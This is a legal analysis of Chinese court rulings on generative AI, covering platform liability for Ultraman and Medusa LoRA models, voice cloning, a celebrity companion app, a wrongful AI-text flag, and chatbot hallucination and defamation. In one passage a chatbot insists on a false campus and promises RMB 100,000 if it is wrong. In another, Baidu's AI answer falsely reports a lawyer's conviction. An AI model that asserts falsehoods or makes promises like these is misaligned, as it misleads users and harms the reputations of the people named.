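The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on 25 September 2024 and published an account of the case in February 2025. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* translates that account into English. The court accepted that a generative AI platform can infringe directly if it carries out an act reserved to the copyright owner. It found no evidence that this platform had done so, or had supplied the infringing works jointly with its users. The users had decided what to upload and publish.

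SCLA's framing of its claim also helps explain why the Hangzhou ruling differed from the Guangzhou one. In Hangzhou, SCLA relied mainly on the right to disseminate a work over information networks, a right the Guangzhou court had not ruled on. The obvious way to infringe that right is to publish a picture or model for others, and users did this. The platform's software generated the pictures, as the Guangzhou website's service had, but the Hangzhou court did not have to decide whether the platform itself had therefore copied the work.

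That left contributory infringement, which requires fault. The court held that the platform did not necessarily have to review training pictures or generated images in advance. Its liability therefore depended on the red-flag rule, and the court considered several signs that it should have known of the infringement:

- **Business model and income.** The company had tailored open-source models to a commercial service and dealt directly with the public, so the court expected it to understand what people used the service for. It earned money from membership fees and points. It also rewarded users for publishing models, sharing links and inviting friends, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.
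- **Fame and display.** Ultraman is well known, and infringing pictures appeared on the home page and under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works". The covers of the LoRA models showed him too.
- **Predictable output.** A provider usually cannot foresee what a random image generator will draw. An Ultraman LoRA model produces Ultraman reliably, and any user can reuse it, so the company should have foreseen that infringing pictures would spread.
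- **Easy precautions left undone.** The user agreement stated that the company would not review what users uploaded and published. The evidence did not clearly show a complaint channel in a prominent place. After SCLA sued, the company blocked content and began checking for intellectual property problems, which showed that it could have done so earlier.

The display of the models is the strongest of these signs. A company that puts a section called "IP Works" on its site can hardly claim it never considered who owned the characters. The income is weaker evidence, because almost every commercial platform earns money from its users' activity, and a membership fee doesn't show that the company knew about any particular model. Earning that income is better seen as a reason to expect more care from the company than as a sign of what it knew.

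Using the company's later measures as evidence against it is more troubling. A platform that cleans up its site after a lawsuit shows that it could have acted sooner, but one that does nothing risks further liability. The inference was fair here because the measures were cheap and the infringing pictures were on the home page. If courts drew the same inference from every improvement a company makes, they would penalise companies for learning from a dispute.

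### The award and the appeal

The court ordered the company to pay RMB 30,000 (about US$4,200), including SCLA's expenses. That was a tenth of the claim but three times the Guangzhou award. The company also had to delete the published Ultraman pictures and LoRA models, stop offering those models, and take measures to prevent further infringement.

The court refused to order the deletion of everything related to Ultraman because users might be keeping pictures privately for study or enjoyment, and some of the material might come from the rights holder itself. It added that using works to train a generative model can count as fair use if there is no evidence that the training is meant to reproduce their original expression, affects their normal use or unreasonably harms the owner. Cai Jing 蔡敬 and Qiu Jiexin 邱洁心, two lawyers at Jincheng Tongda, object in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (2026) that the Copyright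 Law has a closed list of permitted uses that does not include training. CMS reads the courts as applying a lenient standard to training and a stricter one to outputs.

SCLA appealed, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment in case (2024) Zhe 01 Min Zhong 10332, probably on 30 December 2024. CMS, Hogan Lovells, Cai and Qiu, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, all give that date, but the lawyers Song and Wang give 20 December.

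The appeal mostly concerned unfair competition. This claim could have reached further than copyright did, because it covered 18 images and models that merely resembled Ultraman, as well as the training service itself. The Intermediate Court rejected it for three reasons. First, the complaint about the lookalikes rested on SCLA's copyright, and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law only supplements the Copyright Law, so a court should not use it to judge the same conduct twice. Second, the platform had not aimed its training service at Ultraman, since the service produced him only when users supplied Ultraman material. Third, there was not enough evidence that the company had meant to compete dishonestly.

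On that last point, the appeal court saw the measures the company took after the lawsuit as a sign of a constructive attitude, while the trial court had treated them as proof of earlier carelessness. The two findings are compatible, because a company can be careless without being dishonest. But according to Cai and Qiu, SCLA appealed only on unfair competition and related claims, so the appeal did not fully test the trial court's reasoning on when a platform should have known.

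### The Medusa case in Shanghai

On 3 November 2025, the Jinshan District People's Court in Shanghai decided a similar case the other way. It concerned Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. A user surnamed Li took more than twenty screenshots of her, used them in a platform's "Train LoRA" function, and published the results. Cai and Qiu report that there were two models, which Li also sold. Other users could then generate images of Medusa with a prompt.

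The copyright owner sued both Li and the platform. According to the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, the owner alleged that the platform had hosted and recommended infringing models, including models of several other characters from the series, and asked that the platform bear part of the liability.

The court ordered Li to pay RMB 30,000 in damages and RMB 20,000 in expenses for infringing the rights of reproduction and dissemination. It found no infringement of the right of adaptation, because Li had not put enough creative effort into the model or the pictures for them to qualify as new works. The Guangzhou court had found that the right of adaptation was infringed, apparently without considering whether the generated pictures were works in their own right.

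The court found no obvious fault on the part of the platform, which paid nothing. The platform had taken no part in collecting the screenshots, training the models or publishing them. It had a complaint channel, terms on intellectual property and a review before publication, although Li's models had passed that review. When the company received the court papers, it removed all the Medusa models, added keywords to its filter and informed its overseas platform, according to a Chinese newspaper report reproduced in OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025).

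The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld the result on 29 April 2026, as Cai and Qiu report in detail. MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reports that the court confirmed the user's liability and cleared the platform. The appeal court changed part of the reasoning. The trial court had found that both the training and what followed involved reproduction. The appeal court held that training a LoRA model becomes copying only when the model produces something substantially similar to the original. It reasoned that the model retains a "low-rank" statistical compression rather than an encoding of the pictures, so the model will not necessarily reproduce them.

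This describes the mathematics fairly but plays down the purpose of such a model. People train a LoRA model on one character so that it will reproduce that character, and the Hangzhou court relied on how reliably it does so. The new reasoning also makes it harder to say who did the copying. If copying happens at output, many of the copies were made when strangers typed prompts into the platform's system. Li had used the models too, so the court could attribute some copies to Li directly. It did not treat the platform as the copier of the rest, because the platform had supplied only a technical service.

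On fault, the appeal court found that comparing the generated pictures with Medusa took considerable judgment, so the infringement was not obvious to someone paying ordinary attention. It also credited the platform for the report function on its model pages, its review before publication, and its prompt action once it had notice.

### A user's liability for false videos

In March 2026, a Beijing court also placed responsibility on the user, in a case about reputation rather than copyright. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) brought the ruling wider attention in July. An internet user had published AI-generated videos falsely claiming that a dead livestreaming host had relied on pills and alcohol to work and had been pressured to stream for 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued over the damage to its own reputation.

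The court held that people who use AI must verify what it generates before they publish it. This user had not labelled the videos as AI-generated or cited any sources. The court ordered an apology and compensation. The presiding judge, Wu Jiao, said users cannot avoid responsibility for the truth of content by pointing out that AI made it.

The agency's claim was against the user, so the court did not decide what the provider of the video tool would have owed. Providers can be liable even when a user is at fault. In Hangzhou, the platform was liable because it had helped users infringe SCLA's rights.

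### Which facts explain the different results

| | Hangzhou | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Where the models appeared | Home page, "Recommendations" and "IP Works" | The site had an "anime section"; the owner alleged that it recommended infringing models |
| Review before publication | User agreement disclaimed any review | Review in place, but it missed Li's models |
| Complaint channel | None clearly shown in a prominent place | Report function on model pages |
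| How obvious the infringement was | Obvious | Not obvious to ordinary attention |
| Response to the lawsuit | Blocked content and started checks | Removed models and updated keywords |
| Defendants | Platform only | Platform and user |
| Payment | Platform: RMB 30,000 | User: RMB 50,000 |

The platforms' monitoring practices before the owner sued better explain the difference. The speed of removal cannot explain it, because both companies acted once the owner had sued. The Shanghai company had a working system that failed to catch one user's models, whereas the Hangzhou company had announced that it would not check. MLex's *China's AI copyright rulings diverge on platform fault, align on liability baseline* (2025) makes a similar distinction between neutral service providers and more active participants in creating and distributing content.

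Fame is a less convincing explanation, because *Battle Through the Heavens* is also well known. Its animation topped Tencent Video's paid chart in the first half of 2025, according to the newspaper report in the OECD's database. The names may matter more. "Ultraman" refers to one franchise, so a platform has good reason to suspect infringement when the word appears. But "Medusa" is also a figure from Greek myth, and a model with that name could be lawful.

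The Shanghai platform's "anime section" is the hardest fact to reconcile with the Hangzhou ruling. Perhaps a general category does not show that anyone had looked at a particular model, whereas a home page recommendation suggests that a person, or at least the company's software, had selected it. But the owner alleged that the Shanghai platform recommended models too. The Jinshan judgment was still unpublished when Li and colleagues wrote, and the available accounts do not explain how the court dealt with this allegation. The court may also have found it easier to clear the platform because it could order a user to pay, although that is not a legal defence for the platform.

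Ma and colleagues describe a consensus among the Guangzhou, Hangzhou and Shanghai courts that a platform does not infringe directly when users upload the data, write the prompts and publish the results. They say the courts also agree that the platform need not screen everything in advance. The Hangzhou and Shanghai rulings fit this description, but the Guangzhou court held a website directly liable for pictures the site generated from a short prompt. The consensus therefore covers platforms whose users supply the training material, not image generators in general.

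### What a platform has to do to avoid liability

A platform that wants the Shanghai result needs safeguards in place before anyone complains. The easiest are a report button on every model page and terms that prohibit infringement. Cheng Nian, a lawyer quoted in the same newspaper report, recommends a prominent warning in the training function that users need permission for the pictures they upload. Users would see it as they choose pictures, when they are unlikely to remember a clause in a long agreement.

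The platform also needs some review before publication. Cheng suggests checking model names, tags and sample images with both keywords and image recognition. A keyword check alone could miss an Ultraman model that a user names "silver giant" but gives a cover showing Ultraman's face. The Shanghai courts did not require a perfect filter, and neither court required a check of every private upload.

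A platform needs to take more care with anything it promotes. Cheng warns that a company which opens a section for a particular character, or steers users towards generating one, may move from supplying technology to producing content. It would be sensible for staff to check every model before it appears on the home page or earns its creator a reward. There are few enough promoted models that even a company unable to inspect every upload could check them all.

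After receiving a notice, the company should remove every model of the character it can find, update its filters and pass the notice to the user. According to Shanghai Observer's *AI侵权怎么判？金山发布白皮书* (2026), the Jinshan judge Tang Ruoyu said at a press conference on 13 November 2026 that an AI platform does not have to pay compensation if it promptly removes infringing content after notice. Platforms should not rely on that statement alone, because the Shanghai appeal court also asked whether the infringement had been obvious beforehand. A company with Ultraman on its home page would still have to answer that question, even if it took him down quickly.

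## Beijing Internet Court decisions on voices, virtual companions and AI detection

Several of the Beijing Internet Court's AI rulings concern real people, whose voices, names and faces the Civil Code protects as personality rights, whereas the copyright rulings from Guangzhou, Hangzhou and Shanghai concerned fictional characters. The Beijing court has also dealt with a complaint from a user whose own writing a platform had mistaken for AI text.

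On 10 September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court published eight of its AI cases in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of typical cases. Most of them may have limited authority because a trial court chose them from its own decisions, as China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* points out. The voice case and the companion case should carry more weight with other judges because the Supreme People's Court has also named them typical cases.

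### How a voice artist's recordings became a product

Yin, a voice artist, had made recordings for a cultural media company, which owned the copyright in them and gave the audio to a software company under a data agreement. The software company used AI and a single recording to produce a text-to-speech product with a voice like Yin's, which it sold on another company's cloud platform. A dubbing service bought access through a fifth company, connected to the product through a programming interface, and offered the voice unaltered to its own users.

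China Daily's *AI-generated voice mimicry infringes on rights* reports that Yin discovered the voice in audiobooks circulating online and traced it to the dubbing service. Nobody had asked for Yin's permission. Yin sued all five companies. WIPO (2025), the UN agency for intellectual property, gives the amount claimed as RMB 600,000 (about US$84,000).

Article 1023 of the Civil Code protects a person's voice by applying the rules on likeness to it. On 23 April 2024, the court held that this protection extends to a synthetic voice if the general public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it with the speaker by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. It reasoned that a natural voice is unique and stable enough for listeners to identify a person by it, and that a synthetic voice can have the same effect. The court examined the product at a hearing and found it highly consistent with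 Yin's voice, the only voice the software company had used to make it.

The media company and the software company claimed to have valid authorisation. The court held that copyright in a recording does not include the right to let others use the speaker's voice for AI. Similarly, under Article 1019, a photographer who owns the copyright in a portrait still needs the sitter's consent to publish it, unless the law provides otherwise. The distinction makes practical sense because a recording contains only what Yin agreed to read, while the product could make the same voice read an advertisement or a political speech.

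| Company | Part in the chain | Damages | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural media company | Supplied the recordings | RMB 250,000, jointly with the software company | No |
| Software company | Made and sold the synthetic voice | RMB 250,000, jointly with the media company | Yes |
| Cloud platform operator | Ran the platform where the product was on sale | None | No |
| Technology development company | Ordered the product for the dubbing service | None | No |
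| Dubbing service | Offered the voice to its users | None | Yes |

The dubbing service was the provider because it offered the voice to the public. The court found that the service had infringed Yin's rights but was not at fault, because it did not know that the product lacked authorisation, had paid a reasonable price, and could reasonably assume that the seller had Yin's consent. Damages require fault, but the court ordered the apology on the basis of the infringement alone. The court did not need to order the companies to stop, because they had already withdrawn the products.

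This result is more favourable to the provider than the Guangzhou Ultraman ruling two months earlier. The Guangzhou website also called another company's model through an interface, yet it had to pay. The Guangzhou court measured the website's care against the Interim Measures, whereas WIPO lists only Civil Code provisions for the Beijing case. Anyone who sees a picture of Ultraman can also guess that somebody owns the character, while a buyer choosing an unnamed narrator from a catalogue of voices has no similar reason for caution. The defence would presumably fail if the voice belonged to a celebrity, the price was suspiciously low, or the service kept selling the voice after the speaker complained.

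The court also made the two companies that could most easily have prevented the harm pay for it. The media company had worked with Yin and could have asked for her consent, and the software company could have insisted on proof of that consent. A provider that buys synthetic voices would still be wise to ask for proof of the speaker's consent, because an innocent buyer can lose the product and have to apologise.

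The Supreme People's Court named the ruling a typical case on 26 May 2025, according to National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025). Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that the 2026 Opinions treat cloning a recognisable voice without authorisation as an infringement.

### A voice that the public does not recognise

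In December 2024 a Chengdu court dismissed a similar claim over "Meng Shuai", a synthetic voice in a dubbing app. The claimant, a voice actor surnamed Shi, sought RMB 70,000 for lost income and smaller sums for distress and legal fees. *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook that a Beijing party office compiled, includes an account by the lawyer who defended the app's operator.

Shi submitted voiceprint comparisons, which measure the physical features of a sound, showing a similarity of 88.32% to 95.35%. The company then used the same testing platform to compare a man's voice with a woman's and got a score above 60%. The court decided that the test was too unstable to prove copying by itself. It asked instead whether ordinary people could connect the synthetic voice with Shi just by listening, and found that they could not, partly because Shi's delivery changed with each script. The court added that, without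 proof of infringement, Shi had to tolerate reasonable similarity.

Marks & Clerk's *China new ruling on non-infringement of personality rights by AI voice* criticises this test for requiring recognition by the general public, when the Beijing court also accepted recognition within the relevant field. The criticism is a good one, because advertisers and producers may know a voice actor's voice well although the public has never heard the actor's name, and they are the customers the actor loses to a synthetic copy. Even the company's lawyer suggests that courts could consider the industry's perception in cases involving voice actors and streamers.

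For providers, the evidence may matter more than the legal test. In Beijing, nobody disputed that the software company had used Yin's recording. In Chengdu, the company said it had combined open-source and licensed voices, and it produced a recording contract and an authorisation. The court did not require the company to disclose its training data. A company with good records has a strong defence, but a voice actor without access to the model has almost no way to show that those records are incomplete.

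### The companion app that organised its users

The companion case predates ChatGPT. The Supreme People's Court included it among nine typical cases on personality rights that it released on 11 April 2022 (Yu, 2022, *SPC Releases Typical Cases on Protection of Personality Rights*). The case concerned a mobile bookkeeping app in which users could create an "AI companion" to talk to and choose its name, picture and relationship to them, such as boyfriend, sister or mother.

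Many users chose He, a well-known public figure, and uploaded his photographs. The operator's software did several things with this material:

- A clustering algorithm, which groups similar items, sorted the "He" companions by their relationship to the user.
- A recommendation algorithm suggested the character to other users.
- A "training" function let users upload text, photographs and animated pictures that suited the character. Some users helped to review the uploads, and the software filtered and sorted them into a collection for "He".
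- During conversations, the software chose items from this collection to fit the topic and the character, including flirtatious lines and stickers with He's face.

The app therefore seems to have selected stored material, where a modern companion service would compose new replies.

The operator argued that it was a host. Users had created the characters and uploaded the pictures, the user agreement prohibited infringement, and the company had deleted the companions with He's name and face after he sent a notice. Under the notice rule, this could have been enough to avoid damages.

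The court rejected the defence because the operator had done more than store and transmit what users supplied. It had encouraged and organised users to produce infringing material and had then used that material in its service. The Beijing Internet Court's *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories* explains that a company cannot rely on "technology neutrality" when it builds its own purposes into its rules and algorithms and so directly determines a product's core function. The court classified the operator as a content provider, liable for its own infringement. It added that a software company is better placed than an ordinary user to obtain a celebrity's permission.

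The court found that the operator had infringed He's rights to his name and likeness, as well as his general personality rights, which protect dignity and freedom where no specific right applies. It considered this additional protection necessary because users could assign He any relationship they liked and feel that they were really talking to him. The operator had to apologise and pay RMB 203,000 for economic loss, expenses and distress. It appealed but later withdrew the appeal.

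The phrase about building purposes into algorithms is too broad to serve as a test. Every recommendation algorithm has a purpose, usually to keep people watching, so a literal reading would mean that no large video site is still a host. The facts support a narrower rule. The operator combined contributions from many users into a character that it presented as part of its own product, and the companion function would have had no content without them. The Hangzhou platform also recommended infringing material and rewarded its users, but each Ultraman model there remained something that a particular user had made and published, and the court found only contributory infringement.

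A service that offers a menu of real celebrities is much more like the one in the Beijing case than a general chatbot that imitates a celebrity at one user's request, because the chatbot's provider did not set out to collect that person's face and phrases. A service with such a menu would probably still owe damages if it deleted a character only after a complaint. Rules on human-like services, in force since 15 July 2026 according to the law firm Han Kun, now regulate companion apps more directly.

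### The explanation owed for a wrong AI flag

Tang posted just over 200 characters of advice on an online platform, saying that a job would not earn a student much money but could open up new perspectives, and that a long holiday was the best time to learn to drive. The platform classified the post as unlabelled AI-generated content, hid it, and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang appealed to the platform without success, then sued for breach of contract, asking the court to reverse the measures and delete the record of the violation.

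The court accepted that the platform could police AI content. The platform's published rules, which formed part of its contract with users, required them to label such content, and it could use software to check. The dispute was about proof, and the court said the user should normally first produce some evidence of human authorship, such as a draft, an original file or source data. Tang had written a short answer on the spot, so no such evidence existed and demanding it would have been unreasonable.

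The platform, by contrast, controlled both the detection tool and the decision based on its result. It therefore had to prove that the text was AI-generated or give a reasonable explanation of why it thought so. It offered two things:

| What the platform relied on | The court's response |
|---|---|
| Records showing that it had filed its algorithm with the authorities | No clear connection with the decision about this post |
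| Human review, which looked for very obvious signs of human emotion | No scientific basis, and not persuasive |

The court held that the platform had breached the contract by punishing Tang without a factual basis. It ordered the platform to display the answer again and delete the record. The platform appealed but withdrew the appeal, so the judgment stands.

The human review was weak evidence because many people write practical advice without showing emotion, and a chatbot can produce an emotional paragraph on request. The filing records were also weak evidence because filing an algorithm does not show that it classified a particular text correctly.

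Even good figures on a detector's accuracy would leave some doubt about whether AI wrote a particular post. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts by people and 10,000 by AI, and its detector catches 90% of the AI posts while wrongly flagging 2% of the human ones. It will flag 9,000 AI posts and 2,000 human ones, so people will have written about 18% of the flagged posts. The error rate would probably be higher for texts as short as Tang's, because the detector has less text to analyze.

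The court required only a "moderate" explanation and did not list what it must contain. A platform need not publish its source code, and doing so would help people evade detection. The platform could reasonably be expected to state which passages triggered the flag, the software's confidence score, and how often the software is wrong about texts of that length. If it cannot do this, it could attach a cautious notice, such as the "suspected" notice in the Labelling Measures, instead of hiding the post and punishing the author.

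An earlier decision of the same court shows why Tang's choice of claim mattered. A dating platform's algorithm had wrongly flagged a user for "pig-butchering", a fraud in which the criminal builds a romance before asking for money. The court found no infringement because the platform had taken reasonable care. A claim for breach of contract, unlike one for infringement, usually does not require proof of fault, so a user wrongly punished by a careful platform may still succeed under the contract.

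This reasoning could extend to chatbot providers, which must have rules for suspending users who repeatedly enter prohibited material. If a provider suspends a paying customer because of a filter error, a court could expect it to explain the decision, since only the provider controls the filter. The customer would have an easier case than Tang in one respect, because the conversation log would show what the customer had typed. No ruling in the Beijing collection addresses this question.

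The duty to explain also offsets the incentive to over-block that the administrative rules create. A company that lets prohibited or unlabelled material through risks a penalty from the CAC, while over-blocking used to have few consequences for it. After Tang's case, wrongly flagging content is also a legal risk, though a small one, since the court awarded no money.

### Li v. Liu and copyright in an AI-assisted image

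The Beijing Internet Court's most famous AI ruling, Li v. Liu of November 2023, concerns who owns an AI-assisted picture. It does not address providers' duties for their outputs, although people often cite it alongside cases that do.

Li used the image model Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic picture of a young woman at dusk. He wrote prompts describing what to include and leave out, adjusted the settings, and selected the final image. Liu used the picture in an online article and cropped out Li's watermark. The court held that Li's choices showed enough intellectual effort and personal expression for the picture to count as a work, with Li as its author. An AI model cannot be an author under Chinese law. Liu had to apologise and pay RMB 500 (about US$70).

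The decision does not protect every AI picture. According to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (August 2025), a Guilin court held in 2025 that images generated by entering prompts were not a work. The June 2026 issue reports that the Guangzhou Internet Court denied protection to an AI illustration because the claimant had not sufficiently proved the creative process.

Li v. Liu would not support a provider's argument that the user, as author, should also be liable for any infringement. Li's claim concerned his own contribution to a new picture, and the court did not have to decide who is responsible when a service reproduces someone else's character. About three months later, the Guangzhou court held the website itself liable in the Ultraman case.

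### Liability and control over design

The remaining cases in the collection help to explain why the court treats some companies as participants and others as hosts. In one, a former employee of a production company used a website to sell digital models of two virtual characters, one of which had more than 4.4 million followers. The court ordered the seller to pay, but not the website. It considered the type of service, how far the website had intervened in the content, whether it had profited directly, how famous the characters were and how popular the listings were. The appeal court upheld the judgment. Unlike the companion app, which had organised the making of "He", the website had not organised the making of the models.

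Another company built templates for a face-swapping app from the videos of Liao, a blogger who performs in historical costume. It replaced Liao's face with another, and users paid for membership to use the face-swapping functions. The court found no infringement of Liao's likeness, because viewers would recognise the new face, and costume, make-up and lighting can be separated from a person. But it found that the company had infringed Liao's rights in personal information, because replacing the face involved collecting and analysing Liao's facial data without consent. The company argued that a third party had supplied the face-swapping technology and that it had processed no data itself. The court rejected this argument because the company had chosen the videos and made them into templates.

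The court applied similar reasoning to a bookseller whose promoter had combined an education expert's lecture videos with a synthetic copy of the expert's voice. The bookseller had commissioned the promotion and benefited from it, and the sales platform's rules allowed it to review the videos. The court held it jointly liable because it had not checked whether the expert had agreed.

In these cases, liability largely depends on who controls a product's design or chooses its material. A company that decides whose voice to copy, or builds a system to gather a celebrity's photographs, cannot pass responsibility to its users or suppliers. The platform in Tang's case bore the burden of proof for the same reason, since it had chosen the detector and the standard for human review.

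A company's control helps a court decide whether it took part in an infringement, but whether it owes compensation depends on fault. In the voice case, the media company designed nothing but had to pay damages because it had authorised a use of Yin's voice that it had no right to authorise. The dubbing service controlled which voices it offered but paid no damages because it had reason to trust its supplier.

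A general chatbot is harder to classify. Its provider controls the training, filters and interface, which is more control than any of the Beijing defendants had. But the provider does not design the chatbot to make a particular false statement about a particular person, and usually cannot predict that it will.

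## The Hangzhou and Nanjing rulings on false statements by chatbots

Two later rulings concern general-purpose systems of this kind. In Hangzhou, a chatbot gave its user wrong information about a university, and the user lost in court. In Nanjing, Baidu's search engine displayed a false statement that a practising lawyer had gone to prison, and the lawyer won an apology but no money.

### A chatbot's offer of RMB 100,000

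On 29 June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot app about applying to a university. The app gave him inaccurate information about one of the university's campuses. When Liang corrected it, it repeated that the campus existed and offered him RMB 100,000 (about US$14,000) if its answer proved wrong. After Liang supplied admissions information from the university's website, the app admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did so, claiming RMB 9,999. The fullest account of the dispute is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, by the court reporters Song Duoyun 宋朵云 and Wu Yong'an 吴永安 (2026).

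Accounts of the error differ slightly. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the app invented a campus, while City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* reports that the app gave the wrong location for a main campus and adds that Liang was helping a sibling apply.

The judgment dates from December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a commentary by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. On 29 December the court announced that the judgment had taken effect after neither side appealed. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026, which cannot be right if the judgment was already in force. Parties normally have 15 days to appeal, so the court probably delivered the judgment by mid-December.

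Liang argued that the company owed him what its chatbot had offered. The court disagreed for four reasons. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a promise of its own or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to set or convey any intention to pay. Neither ordinary expectations nor business practice made it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise. Finally, nothing showed that the company had indicated it would be bound by what the model wrote.

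Only the first reason applies to every chatbot. A shop that lets a chatbot quote prices or approve refunds is using it to convey the shop's own terms. Customers have good reason to rely on those terms, so the shop would find it hard to invoke this ruling.

### A service and not a product

The court held that the chatbot was a service, as the Interim Measures call it, and not a "product" under the Product Quality Law. The ordinary fault rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code therefore applied, and Liang had to show that the company was careless, which would not have been necessary if the chatbot had been a product. The court again gave four reasons, some stronger than others.

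The first was that a general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable standard for inspecting its quality. This had become less true by then, because the new security standard covers inaccurate answers in sensitive fields. But its pass rates apply to a whole sample of questions and would not help a judge decide whether a particular answer was defective.

The court also reasoned that generated information is not usually highly dangerous. That seems relevant to a different rule, the strict liability that Chinese law imposes for highly dangerous activities such as handling explosives. A manufacturer is liable for a defect in its product even if the product, like a kettle, is not highly dangerous.

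The third reason was that providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control what their systems generate. A battery maker is liable even though it cannot foresee which battery will catch fire, but it works to a fixed design. Xiao Wan 肖芄, a presiding judge at the Hangzhou court, wrote in a comment published with Song and Wu's article that a traditional product has clear limits on its form, functions and risks, while each of a chatbot's outputs is unique and cannot be fully reproduced.

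The fourth reason was a policy concern that strict liability could overburden providers and hold back the industry. This looks like the real reason for the decision. It is a choice about who should bear the losses from errors that nobody yet knows how to eliminate, and the EU, which treats software as a product, has chosen differently.

The ruling does not take all software out of product liability. 浙江法治报 (2026), a Zhejiang legal newspaper, distinguishes the app in this case from a robot with AI software installed and from more accurate applications built for one industry. The clearest contrast is a car case described in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026). The buyer chose an electric car because of claims about its automatic emergency braking, which turned out to have substantial limitations. The manual warned that the system could not replace the driver. A court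 in Huaihua still found that the system fell short of what consumers could reasonably expect and was unreasonably dangerous, whereas warnings helped the company win in Hangzhou.

### The graded duty of care

Because liability depended on fault, the court had to decide how careful the company should have been. It set a duty of care with three grades, using what Chinese lawyers call dynamic systems theory, in which a judge weighs several factors together and the standard changes with the technology.

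| Subject of the duty | What the court expects | How the company had met it |
|---|---|---|
| Content the law prohibits | Strict review | Not at issue, since a wrong campus is not prohibited content |
| The system's limits | A conspicuous statement that answers may be wrong, and an immediate warning where personal safety, property or other major interests are at stake | Notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface |
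| Accuracy | The technical measures common in the industry, so that reliability reaches the market average | Retrieval-augmented generation, several layers of safeguards, and a completed filing and security assessment |

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up relevant documents and then writes its answer from them, which reduces errors but does not eliminate them. The court did not demand more because Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires only effective measures to improve accuracy, and because no provider of a general chatbot could check every answer on every subject. The court would expect more of services for healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship.

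Cheng Xiao 程啸, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case alongside Judge Xiao, described the first grade as an obligation of result. If the system generates prohibited content, the provider has broken the law and is at fault. Accuracy is an obligation of conduct, which a provider meets by taking suitable precautions, even if the answer is wrong.

This grading works well for the campus case but poorly for defamation. A false report of a conviction is inaccurate, but Article 4 also forbids content that infringes someone's reputation. If such a report belongs in the first grade, every defamatory output proves fault, and the provider is in effect strictly liable. The same professor's longer article on reputation claims, *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (Cheng Xiao, 2026), avoids this result by treating providers' statutory duties as obligations of conduct, so a false output is not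 by itself a breach.

### Why Liang could not show a loss

Liang would probably have lost even if the company had been careless. He complained of a missed chance to apply and of the cost of checking facts and suing. These are pure economic losses, meaning losses without injury to a person, reputation or property. When someone's rights in one of those are infringed, the infringement itself suggests unlawful conduct, but someone claiming only economic loss must first show that the defendant broke a duty.

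Liang also offered no valid evidence that he had suffered the losses. The court found no causation either, because the false information had not materially affected the decision about where to apply. Liang had challenged the answer in the same conversation and then found the correct information himself, so his case is a poor test of how a court would treat someone who believed a chatbot.

### The lawyer and his namesake's conviction

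Li Xiaoliang 李小亮, a lawyer in Nanjing, often searched for his own name. In September 2024 he found that Baidu was suggesting searches such as whether he had been sentenced and when he had left prison. Red Star News 红星新闻 (2026), in *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权*, sets out the sequence from the judgment:

- On 25 September, Li recorded the suggested searches.
- On 27 September, he sent a letter to Baidu's legal department. He also complained through a Baidu advertising hotline, a Baidu email address and Beijing's government hotline.
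- On 30 September, a search for how many years "lawyer Li Xiaoliang" had received produced an "AI smart answer". It stated that he had been given three years for causing an explosion, and it displayed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robes.

The false claim of a conviction came with a link to a criminal judgment against someone named Li Xiaoliang. Baidu later explained that its model had matched the lawyer's photograph to a source about a person with the same name. The same feature had correctly answered a similar question, about when the lawyer had left prison, by saying there was no sign he had ever been there.

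Baidu and the hotline replied to Li by telephone and email. Li said that Baidu had not blocked the material, or that it kept reappearing after Baidu reported dealing with it. He sued, asking for deletion, an apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months, RMB 150,000 (about US$21,000) for lost working time, and damages for distress, according to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026).

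Baidu's defence changed as the case went on. It first said that the content came from third-party websites and that it had dealt with the problem after receiving the court papers. It then called the answer a highly accidental product of an early stage of the technology. On appeal, it argued that the important words in the query were the name and "how many years", not "lawyer". It also argued that it could not have foreseen the harm and that the principle of technological neutrality should protect it. Li replied that he would hardly search for his own prison sentence. He had clicked on a phrase that Baidu recommended.

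The Jiangbei New Area court in Nanjing found that the photograph made it clear the answer was about Li, and that Baidu was at fault because it had used AI to combine the text and the picture. The suggested searches did not infringe Li's rights, presumably because they were only phrased as questions about whether he had a conviction. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment. It called the provider a content producer and publisher with a higher duty to review information that it processes and displays, as Workers' Daily 工人日报 (2026) reports in *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？*. The date of the appeal ruling is unclear, but OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026) records the ruling in an entry of 7 May.

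The Supreme People's Court has also referred to a case about an invented criminal record. This is probably Li's case, because the facts match, but the press reports on Li do not connect the two.

### An apology and a blocked name

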